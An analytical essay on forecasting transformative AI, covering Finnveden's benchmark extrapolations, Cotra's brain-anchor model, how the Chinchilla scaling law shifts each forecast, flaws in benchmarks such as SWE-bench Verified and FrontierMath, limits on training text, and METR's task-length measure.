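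The last step was to convert loss into compute. Kaplan's paper contained two laws that eventually conflict. The first gives the lowest loss for a compute budget, with data growing slowly. The second gives the loss for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. Since a model has to process each token at least once, which takes about 6ND FLOP, the second law sets a minimum on the compute needed for any loss. Beyond about a trillion parameters, the first law predicts reaching losses with less compute than that minimum. Finnveden used the second law and assumed a single pass through the data, so tokens grow as N^0.74 and compute as N^1.74. As a check, he noted that GPT-3 had used about six times as much compute as this rule implies for its loss, which he attributed to smaller models needing more than one pass through their data.

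### What near-perfect scores would cost

Finnveden assumed that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP. The table gives his judgements with approximate costs at 2020 prices.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Training FLOP | Cost | Would scores be near-perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3 × 10^25 | $100 million | He would be somewhat surprised |
| 1,000 times | 3 × 10^26 | $1 billion | The least that could be enough |
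| 10,000 times | 3 × 10^27 | $10 billion | Possibly |
| 100,000 to 1 million times | 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | More likely than not |

The last row assumes the methods of 2020. Better software would lower the cost and a shortage of good text might raise it, so Finnveden reduced his estimate by about a factor of ten, to between $10 billion and $100 billion. Cheaper hardware would reduce that to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. He didn't name a year, but these figures imply that a large company could afford the training run by some point between about 2025 and 2030.

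The supply of text was a possible obstacle. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held slightly more than a trillion usable tokens. Finnveden thought developers could find at least ten times as much by adding books, more of the web and perhaps video. Running the model could also be expensive. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-3, a model about 180 times larger would cost one cent per word, about the same as paying someone $10 an hour to write 15 words a minute.

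For that money he expected a system that could easily learn the short-horizon jobs in Cotra's report, such as handling customer calls and writing routine code. He thought it would probably not automate most economic activity, and that it would remain much worse than people at many important tasks. None of the tests measured long-term planning or the ability to produce new scientific ideas. His threshold therefore gives a date for something short of transformative AI, and he needed another argument to get from that date to one for transformative AI.

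### Agreement with Cotra's parameter count

Finnveden's argument came from Cotra's draft, which models a network as needing about the same number of parameters to match people on long tasks as on short ones, but more compute to train. GPT-3's effective horizon is a single token, which takes a person about a quarter of a second to read. If the test results show how large a model must be to match people at that horizon, a model of the same size should be large enough for every other horizon. Finnveden could then treat his curve as an independent estimate of the parameter count that Cotra had derived from the brain.

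Under his scaling law, 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute is enough to train a model 750 to 2,800 times larger than GPT-3, or about 1.3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^14 parameters. This range includes Cotra's central figure of about 3 × 10^14. He concluded that his extrapolation was consistent with her median and gave it some support.

The support is modest because her 80 percent interval ran from 3 × 10^11 parameters, less than twice the size of GPT-3, to 10^18, so even a very different extrapolation would have fallen inside it. Finnveden also doubted that near-perfect scores on these tests amounted to human ability on short tasks. The tests covered only a small, language-based part of what people can do in a moment, which would make his estimate too low. On the other hand, researchers who cared about short tasks might find a much more efficient way to do them than enlarging GPT-3, which would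 make it too high. He thought an overestimate slightly more likely, and he wasn't sure that horizon length was a coherent idea.

### PaLM, GPT-4 and BIG-Bench

*PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) made a first check of the S-curves fitted to GPT-3 by adding the scores of Google's PaLM to the graph without refitting the curves. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. Its average score was on the trend, as were its scores for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. Its score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was above the trend. Its scores on factual questions, passage completion and the Winograd tests, which require working out what a pronoun refers to, were below it.

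Finnveden considered this slightly disappointing for PaLM, because Google had two more years of research to draw on than OpenAI did for GPT-3, so PaLM should have beaten a curve based on GPT-3's methods. He gave little weight to the average because he had weighted the categories arbitrarily.

In 2023 Finnveden added Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4, and converted his horizontal axis from Kaplan's scaling law to Hoffmann's. PaLM-2 was again about on trend, though its position on the graph relied on a leaked figure for its size. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 tests he used. GPT-4 did better than expected on grade-school science questions, worse on a test of pronouns and a test of reading with arithmetic, and as expected on everyday common sense. Its average was on trend or just below. From the updated graph, Finnveden estimated that reaching 90 percent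 of the maximum score would take about one more order of magnitude of compute, and reaching 95 percent about three.

All these curves rely heavily on GPT-3 and its smaller versions. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) describes this as a common weakness of such fits. Researchers often use three to five models from a single family, and the resulting predictions apply only within that family because families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability.

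David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) used a wider set of models, with 11 architectures in 36 sizes spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen estimated each model's loss from its parameters and tokens, converted that loss into the compute an optimally trained model would need to reach it, and fitted a sigmoid to the scores. To test the method, he fitted the curve without the largest models and used it to predict their scores. Predictions of overall scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points.

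The error grew when he predicted further ahead. Single tasks were harder to predict than overall scores. More than half of the single-task predictions came within 10 percent, but a few were far off, particularly on multiple-choice tasks. The method also can't predict a steep rise if every model in the sample is still close to guessing.

Based on the trend at the time, Owen expected models to exceed human level on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP. He took human level to be a score of 80 percent and gave about a 90 percent chance of reaching it by 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Models passed that score within months. Google's technical report on its Gemini models, published in December 2023, gave scores of 83.6 percent for Gemini Ultra and 83.1 percent for GPT-4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of its harder tasks. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute at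 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of Owen's central figure. The comparison is imperfect because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which tends to raise scores on these tasks. Still, they reached human level by this measure without an accompanying economic transformation.

### When a model matches the annotators

A natural language processing (NLP) researcher had warned of this gap in an exchange under Finnveden's first post. Annotators who write the answer key for a language test often disagree, especially when they judge short passages without context, as in the common task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose a fifth of the questions have two defensible answers and the key records whichever one an annotator chose. A person who understands every sentence perfectly will score about 90 percent. So will a model that answers the unambiguous questions correctly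 but can only guess between the two defensible answers on the rest.

The researcher called this limit a noise ceiling, above which a test can't distinguish a better model from a worse one. The main example was SuperGLUE. T5, a Google language model from 2019, almost matched the human score after training on SuperGLUE's tasks, yet nobody thought it was close to being transformative. When the ceiling is that low, a model can reach the human score because people were unreliable at the task, even if the model is unreliable too. Test designers can make a test more demanding by changing a question slightly and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should, or by searching for questions that people agree on and the model gets wrong. Adversarial NLI, one of the tests in Finnveden's set, was built from such a search, and GPT-3 did very badly on it.

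Finnveden agreed that it would be much harder to build a model that beats people on every question anyone could devise, but he didn't think transformative AI required that. People and machines have different strengths, so by the time machines are better at everything, they will already be far better at most things. Computers beat the best human chess players in the 1990s, yet long afterwards a human working with a computer could still outplay a computer alone. Requiring machines to win in every situation would have dated their victory at least 20 years too late. He preferred to ask how reliable a worker needs to be in a typical job. An error rate between 0.1 and 1 percent seemed fine to him for many tasks, including all the short-horizon jobs he had taken from Cotra. Because test writers select difficult and ambiguous questions, he guessed that 90 percent on a test would correspond to at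 least 99 percent in ordinary use.

The researcher rejected this last guess. Test writers choose questions that are easy to score and on which models can make steady progress, and a model with a high score may fail within minutes of ordinary use. The tests also leave out most of the work in a job. Choosing the right label for a sentence is a small part of what a journalist or a customer service agent does. A journalist decides what is newsworthy, finds sources and judges whether to trust them, and a customer service agent has to operate a complicated computer system while talking.

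The chess example is a good argument against requiring a model to be superior in everything, but it doesn't remove the noise ceiling. If the answer key limits everyone to 90 percent, the test can't show whether a model has reached the 99 percent reliability that Finnveden wanted, and he had no data to support his conversion from one to the other.

### Faults in the tests and in the testing

Test writers have since turned to harder problems whose answers a program can check. This avoids disagreement between annotators, but it has created other ceilings.

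SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source software. A model gets a description of each bug and the code from before it was fixed, and hidden tests check whether the model's own fix works. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 tasks. For example, one hidden test accepted only fixes that contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description.

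If no legitimate fix could pass those 82 tasks, the highest attainable score was about 84 percent. A forecaster who assumed a maximum of 100 percent would have thought scores were slowing because models were struggling with difficult software, when they were actually close to this limit.

In the same audit, every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. The models must have seen these tasks in training, which pushes their scores up. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. A score of 80 percent could therefore include some remembered answers and exclude some correct work. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it flawed.

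FrontierMath Tier 4 began in 2025 as 50 unpublished, research-level mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the problems can take experts weeks, and GPT-5 Pro held the record at 13 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro later raised it to 38 percent. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring, but this access doesn't seem to have helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports scores of 25 percent on the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent on the rest, a difference small enough to be chance.

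Errors in the answer key were a bigger problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June, reported errors in 42 percent of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had been impossible to get right as marked, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62 percent on the original Tier 4 set.

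On that assumption, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent was about three fifths of the highest possible score. A forecaster extending the trend also has to rescore the older models on the 43 remaining problems, because results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 percent, for less money, with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. It still scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter harness when its reasoning effort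 was set to "none".

OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change to the harness for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. The comparable figures are 7.8 percent for Sol and 62.7 percent for Astra. A trend line through the mismatched scores would show the benchmark as almost complete, when more than a third of it remains by the comparable measure.

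It isn't obvious which harness to use when comparing models with people. The Standard harness treats every developer's model alike, but the Provider Adapter comes closer to letting a model remember earlier moves and the reasons for them, as a person playing the games does. ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than this median on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

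### Where to draw the line

The sigmoid makes it simple to calculate how far the choice of a human-level score moves the forecast date, even when the test is sound. The odds of a correct answer are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, which gives 4 to 1 at 80 percent, 19 to 1 at 95 percent and 99 to 1 at 99 percent. On a sigmoid, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies these odds by the same factor.

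The table compares two slopes. The steep curve is illustrative and assumes that ten times the compute triples the odds. The shallow curve follows Finnveden's 2023 reading that going from 90 to 95 percent takes a hundred times the compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 1.45. The shorter delays assume that effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, and the longer ones assume a factor of 2.4, the two rates used earlier.

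| Threshold raised from 80% to | Extra compute, steep curve | Delay | Extra compute, shallow curve | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 times | 0.7 to 2 years | 150 times | 2 to 6 years |
| 95% | 26 times | 1.4 to 4 years | 15,000 times | 4 to 11 years |
| 99% | 830 times | 3 to 8 years | 400 million times | 8 to 23 years |

If average annotators score 80 percent on a test and experts score 95 percent, defining human level by the expert score delays the forecast by 1 to 11 years. The bottom right of the table extrapolates the shallow curve far beyond what the data support. An average over many tests also doesn't follow a single sigmoid, because the tests with the slowest progress slow its rise near the top.

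A higher threshold also makes the date less certain. On the steep curve, a score near 80 percent rises by about 18 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so Owen's typical error of 6 points corresponds to a factor of about two in compute. A score near 95 percent rises by only about 5 points per tenfold increase, so the same error corresponds to a factor of 14.

Forecasters still have a good reason to want the higher threshold. If a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the job correctly 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent, the figure is 82 percent. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids part of this problem by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete.

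A forecaster can also raise the threshold by choosing a harder test. Models passed the human mark on BIG-Bench in 2023, before FrontierMath Tier 4 existed, and GPT-5.4 Pro later set a record on Tier 4 with only 38 percent. Measuring models against mathematicians instead of BIG-Bench's raters therefore moves the date by years. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is harder still and has no human level, because it consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. A model scores by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent. Such a low score would be a failure on an ordinary test, but here it doesn't place the model below human level.

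Some evidence about working mathematicians doesn't depend on a benchmark threshold. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that authors acknowledged using AI in 25 percent of mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in 6 percent. These shares also depend on how willing authors are to disclose their use of AI.

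## Why one discovery moved the two forecasts in opposite directions

Cotra and Finnveden both drew on Kaplan's scaling law in their 2020 forecasts. In March 2022, Hoffmann's team at DeepMind corrected that law and showed how to train a better model with the same amount of compute. Their result moves the date for transformative AI later in Cotra's calculation but earlier in an extrapolation of benchmark scores.

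### The same budget spent two ways

DeepMind's largest language model at the time was Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model size for Gopher's training compute of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They tested the prediction by using the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

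| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-Bench (62 varied language tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples given) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four MMLU subjects and four BIG-Bench tasks. It also had a quarter of the parameters, so it took much less compute to run.

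Besides size and amount of data, DeepMind changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the way text was split into tokens and the mixture of sources between the two models. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include material from the tests. Hoffmann's team therefore put less weight on tests of plain text prediction than on MMLU and BIG-Bench, where they thought this was less of a concern.

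Earlier forecasts give a rough idea of how many months of progress the gain represents. In 2021, a group of 73 experienced forecasters predicted the best MMLU score for the next two summers. Their average forecast was 57.1 percent for June 2022 and 63.4 percent for June 2023, a rise of 6.3 points in a year. At that pace, Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead over Gopher, achieved with no increase in compute, represents about 14 months of progress.

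### The date when the size of the model is fixed

The discovery affects Cotra's forecast through one exponent. She assumed that the data a model needs grows as N^0.8, but under Hoffmann's law it grows about as fast as N. The researcher Jacob Hilton worked out the consequence in a reply to the blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who had shared the paper on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site.

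Suppose a transformative model has to be 100,000 times larger than current ones. It needs 100,000^0.8, or 10,000, times as much data under Cotra's exponent, and 100,000 times as much under Hoffmann's law. Training a model of that size therefore takes ten times as much compute as the forecaster previously thought. This makes the forecast date 2.6 years later if effective compute grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and about one year later if it grows by a factor of 10.7.

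Cotra's own figures give almost the same result. In her worked example for a brain-sized model, the formula required 6.5 × 10^14 data points for 3 × 10^14 parameters. At twenty tokens per parameter, the same model would need 6 × 10^15 tokens, about nine times as many.

The effect would have been much larger for anyone who had relied on Kaplan's rule alone. Under that rule, data grows as N^0.37, so the correction for a model 100,000 times larger is a factor of about 1,400. This delays the date by eight years at the slower growth rate and three at the faster. Cotra avoided most of this delay because her distribution already gave substantial weight to exponents of 1 and above. After rereading it, nostalgebraist concluded that the discovery mattered less to her forecast than it had first seemed. Hilton also applied his estimate of "a few years" only to the extent that a forecaster puts weight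 on the neural-network anchors. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the exponent.

### The date when performance is fixed

A forecaster who extrapolates test scores has a different question, which is how much compute it takes to reach a given loss. Gopher and Chinchilla provide a concrete case. Suppose DeepMind had kept to 300 billion tokens and tried to match Chinchilla by enlarging Gopher. The loss formula gives the necessary size N when the reducible losses of the two models are equal:

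A/N^α + B/(3 × 10^11)^β = A/(7 × 10^10)^α + B/(1.4 × 10^12)^β

The answer depends heavily on which version of the constants goes into the formula.

| Constants | Chinchilla's reducible loss | Loss due to having only 300 billion tokens | Size needed to match Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as printed | 0.247 | 0.251 | No size is enough |
| Hoffmann, before rounding | 0.227 | 0.221 | About 430 times Gopher |
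| Besiroglu | 0.157 | 0.132 | About 8 times Gopher |

With the printed constants, the loss from Gopher's limited data alone exceeds Chinchilla's whole reducible loss, so even an infinitely large Gopher would not match Chinchilla. This result comes from the rounding of β. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla on the same data, but training it would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times what Chinchilla took. A forecaster who had expected developers to keep using 300 billion tokens should therefore expect Chinchilla's level of performance 2.2 years earlier at the slower growth rate, or ten months earlier at the faster one.

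The figure of eight times is probably too low. A model that size would have about 0.14 tokens per parameter, and the formula is least reliable at such low ratios. Besiroglu's team left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, when fitting the formula, because those runs had far higher losses than others with similar compute budgets, for reasons nobody knows.

The saving is smaller if the target is Gopher's performance. With the re-estimated constants, a 47-billion-parameter model trained on 890 billion tokens reaches Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute. The new recipe saves more for targets further beyond Gopher, because extra parameters do little for a model trained on too little data. With 300 billion training tokens, a model of any size does no better than a compute-optimal model trained with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, only about three times Gopher's budget.

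Estimates of the waste at other companies shrink in the same way. Nardo used Hoffmann's printed constants to calculate that Google could have trained a model as good as PaLM with a quarter of the compute, and had therefore wasted $9 million of about $12 million. With the re-estimated constants, the saving is about half. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that many other studies relied on the faulty values, including Owen's work on predicting benchmark scores.

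A performance-based forecast can also become longer, depending on which of Kaplan's formulas it started from. Nardo found that Hoffmann's formula gives a higher loss than Kaplan's for most very large models, partly because Kaplan's has no floor and so can't remain true as models grow without limit. nostalgebraist suspected that the flaw in Kaplan's learning-rate schedule caused another error in the same direction. It would have inflated the loss most in the runs with the least data, making the fitted curve fall too quickly as data increased. If so, a forecaster who had extended that curve a long way should add some time back, though neither Nardo nor nostalgebraist estimated how much.

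### The argument in 2022

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied to Hilton that the discovery should shorten timelines overall, because developers could now reach any level of performance with less compute than earlier projections implied. nostalgebraist agreed that real progress would be faster, unless good text ran short, but explained why Cotra's calculation would still produce a later date. Her parameter count is based on the amount of computation a brain performs, so it stays the same however much training improves. Someone who uses it is always waiting for a "sufficiently expensive model", one that takes about as much computation to run as a brain, even if models that take less keep getting better.

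Hilton accepted the distinction but thought the shortening effect was much smaller than the other. He argued that it would matter only if the discovery amounted to several years of progress beyond what a forecaster had already expected, and he didn't think the discovery came close to that.

Cotra's assumptions partly support Hilton. In her model, algorithmic progress already halves the compute requirement every two to three years. Reaching Gopher's loss with half the compute is one such halving, and it came about a year and a half after her report, so by that measure the discovery was only slightly ahead of schedule. Reaching Chinchilla's loss with a seventh of the compute is nearly three halvings, which would put the discovery well ahead of schedule, but that comparison assumes that developers would otherwise have kept training on 300 billion tokens indefinitely.

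Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, thought that anyone extrapolating performance should expect AI sooner, unless they had been counting on an even bigger improvement. He thought the answer was less clear for Cotra's method. Changing only the data exponent gives a later date, and he wasn't sure that the new result gave any reason to change the model size too. He wrote that people who trusted the method should perhaps expect AI later.

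Nardo moved the disagreement to the choice of anchor. A forecaster can predict when a model will have as many parameters as the brain has synapses, or when one will have processed as much data as a person or a species. Under Hoffmann's law, more of each compute budget goes to data and less to model size, so the predicted date is later for the parameter anchor and earlier for the data anchor.

The trend lines in Nardo's report, which cover language models published from 2018 to 2022, can be used to estimate when each threshold would be reached. If developers keep dividing compute between parameters and data as they did before, models reach 3 × 10^14 parameters in early 2030. If they divide the same compute by Hoffmann's law, models reach that size in 2033. For the data in a person's evolutionary history, Nardo assumed 100,000 words a day for two million years, or about 1.5 × 10^14 tokens.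 Training data reaches that amount in 2030 under the old division and in 2027 under Hoffmann's law. These dates ignore any limit on the supply of text.

The data anchor also has problems. On the same assumption of 100,000 words a day, a person meets fewer than four billion tokens in 50 years. By 2020, GPT-3 had been trained on about 80 times that many, and it didn't transform the economy. The evolutionary figure avoids this problem, but it assumes that the experience of one ancestor per generation adds up to something like a training set.

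### Three ways to repair the brain anchor

Kokotajlo suggested lowering the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs, and the loss formula can be used to estimate by how much. If each of Cotra's data points is a token, her brain-sized model takes about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP to train and has a reducible loss of 0.0124 with the re-estimated constants. A compute-optimal model reaches the same loss with about a third as many parameters (1.1 × 10^14) and about a quarter less compute (9 × 10^29 FLOP), training on 1.4 × 10^15 tokens.

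With this change, the discovery brings Cotra's date forward by a few months instead of delaying it by two and a half years. The exact figures are unreliable because the calculation extrapolates the formula thousands of times beyond the largest models in Hoffmann's experiments. The change of direction is more reliable, because a better split of the compute budget can't increase the compute needed to reach a given loss.

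Shah's doubt still applies, since Cotra derived the model's size from the brain and never set a target loss. The discovery could affect her estimate in one way, because her tenfold adjustment to the brain's computation rested partly on comparisons between AI models and animals. If those models had too little training data, properly trained models of the same size would have compared better, and the adjustment should be smaller. But her main example was AlphaStar, which learned by playing a video game, and Hoffmann's experiments on text are weak evidence about whether it had enough data.

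A reader of Shah's summary offered another explanation, arguing that the brain itself is undertrained. If a person gets far too little experience for a brain of that size, a much smaller model trained on the right amount of data should be able to match it. Evolution might well have produced this imbalance, because the longer childhood needed for more experience may have been a greater disadvantage than a larger brain. A longer childhood makes an animal more likely to die before it reproduces, while a larger brain mainly requires more food.

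The scaling law, however, gives an absurd result when applied to people. With the re-estimated constants, a network of any size that has read only four billion tokens does no better than a compute-optimal model with about a billion parameters. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger and still couldn't match a person. People must therefore learn far more from each word than language models do, or get most of what they know from their other senses. Either way, the transformer's scaling law doesn't describe the brain and can't be used to estimate how much smaller a properly trained substitute could be. Participants in the discussion raised this objection, noting that biological learning may follow a better law.

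A forecaster can also leave the model size alone and accept the later date, but this raises the standard for arrival. A brain-sized model trained by Hoffmann's rule has a reducible loss of about 0.008, roughly a third lower than that of the model Cotra originally forecast. The forecaster would be requiring a better system without any new reason to think it necessary. This choice makes sense for someone who believes that certain abilities require a network of a certain size, however long it trains. Otherwise, Kokotajlo's repair is the most consistent because it keeps the original standard.

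### Which gains in efficiency bring the date forward

The same difficulty arises with other improvements. The table shows how each forecast changes if the forecaster takes the brain's computation per second as given and adjusts nothing else to compensate.

| Improvement | Date for a brain-sized model | Date for a given test score |
|---|---|---|
| Spending more of the budget on data and less on size | Later | Earlier |
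| Less data needed per parameter | Earlier | Earlier |
| Fewer parameters needed for the same ability | No change | Earlier |
| Less arithmetic per parameter | Later | Earlier |
| More computation per dollar | Earlier | Earlier |

If a model needs half as many tokens per parameter, both forecasters can halve their compute requirement. Besiroglu and colleagues mention one such finding, that better text lowers the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Nardo expected more such findings, because people learn language from much less text than machines do. Nardo compared language models to a marathon runner who reaches halfway in a good time and then notices that her shoelaces are untied, a discovery that should raise expectations for the second half.

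Commenters replied that anyone can tie a shoelace, but nobody knew how to make a language model learn as efficiently as a child, and that research programmes can stall for years. One added that each large improvement found also leaves one fewer to discover. Nardo's argument establishes that there is room for progress, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how fast that progress will happen.

An improvement that lets a smaller model do the same work doesn't directly affect the forecast based on a brain-sized model, because that model's size is fixed in advance. Cotra's general allowance for algorithmic progress already covers such improvements, so a forecaster who also lowers the parameter count by hand may count them twice.

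Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic per parameter by using only part of the network for each token. Developers adopted this technique to save money, but in Cotra's calculation it pushes the date back. The calculation fixes the compute used to run the model at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, so halving the arithmetic per parameter doubles the number of parameters. Under Hoffmann's rule, the larger model needs twice as much data, and training it takes twice as much compute.

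Cheaper hardware has the expected effect on both forecasts. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the price of computation falls tenfold in a little under six years. Cotra assumed that prices would halve every two and a half years, which implies a tenfold fall in a little over eight years.

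### A brain-sized run under the Chinchilla rule

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 tokens, and training it takes about 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP, very close to Cotra's median for the short-horizon anchor. The training run would have cost about $27 trillion at the price she projected for 2025.

Training runs are still far smaller. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a newer and less certain New York Times count of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The brain-sized run is about 22,000 times larger than Grok 4's and 11,000 times larger than Astra's.

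According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training compute would rise from Astra's level to 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP in about six years, or around 2032. But training compute can't grow faster than the world's supply of chips for long, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that slower rate, reaching 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP would take nearly eight years, until about 2034. Neither estimate accounts for better algorithms.

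A large training run also doesn't guarantee a capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods. A forecaster using the brain anchor would have recorded Grok 4 as the largest step forward of its time, even though test scores changed little.

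The supply of text is a harder limit. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for several passes through it. The brain-sized run needs 20 times the central estimate and six times the upper bound. By the paper's calculation, the whole stock would support a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is about 200 times smaller than the brain-sized run.

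In 2022 Nardo put this stock at 3.2 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it by the end of 2023. An earlier study by Villalobos's group put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, which would last until 2024. The group raised its estimate after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers, and that models could be trained on the same text several times with little loss of quality. Its median date for when all the text would be in use moved to 2028. There would be enough text for the brain-sized run only if the estimate were revised upward again by almost as large a factor.

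Commercial incentives tend to use up the text sooner. Developers who want models that are cheap to run deliberately train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about ten times as many tokens as the rule prescribes. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would run out of text by 2027 if they exceeded the ratio fivefold, and by 2025 if they exceeded it a hundredfold.

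Once the text runs out, developers can still enlarge their models while keeping the data fixed. Villalobos's group estimated that the gains from this could level off at the equivalent of, at most, a hundredfold increase in compute for compute-optimal training. Starting from 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundredfold increase gives 5 × 10^30, about half of what the brain-sized run requires. Their model used Hoffmann's original constants. With the re-estimated ones, the limit is about 2 × 10^30.

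A brain-sized model trained on only 300 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, a twentieth of the full run, but it would have nearly twice the reducible loss of the fully trained version. A forecast based on size alone would ignore that difference and imply that a shortage of text brings transformative AI closer, by making the rest of the training pointless. A forecast based on the brain anchor therefore has to specify how well the model is trained as well as how large it is.

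Developers could also train on data other than human text. Villalobos's group counts a second of video as about 30 tokens, so 6 × 10^15 tokens is equivalent to more than six million years of footage. AI systems can keep producing new text, but when the group published its estimate in 2024, such text had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Public text is less relevant to Cotra's longer horizons, because a model that learns by carrying out tasks needs places to practise and a way to judge the results, and developers have to build both.

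## Using task length as the threshold

A score can't rise above 100 percent, so a forecaster who follows test scores has to change tests every few years. Scores on successive tests don't form a single trend, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR connected them by rating each task according to how long it takes a skilled person. This scale has no maximum, so a forecaster can set the threshold at an hour, a month or a year of work and extend the same trend to that point.

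### From success rates to a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and related research. The tasks take a person from about a second to about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

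METR timed skilled professionals, who averaged about five years' experience, on most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR estimated the length instead. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. Kwa's team fitted an S-curve to each model's results:

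p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

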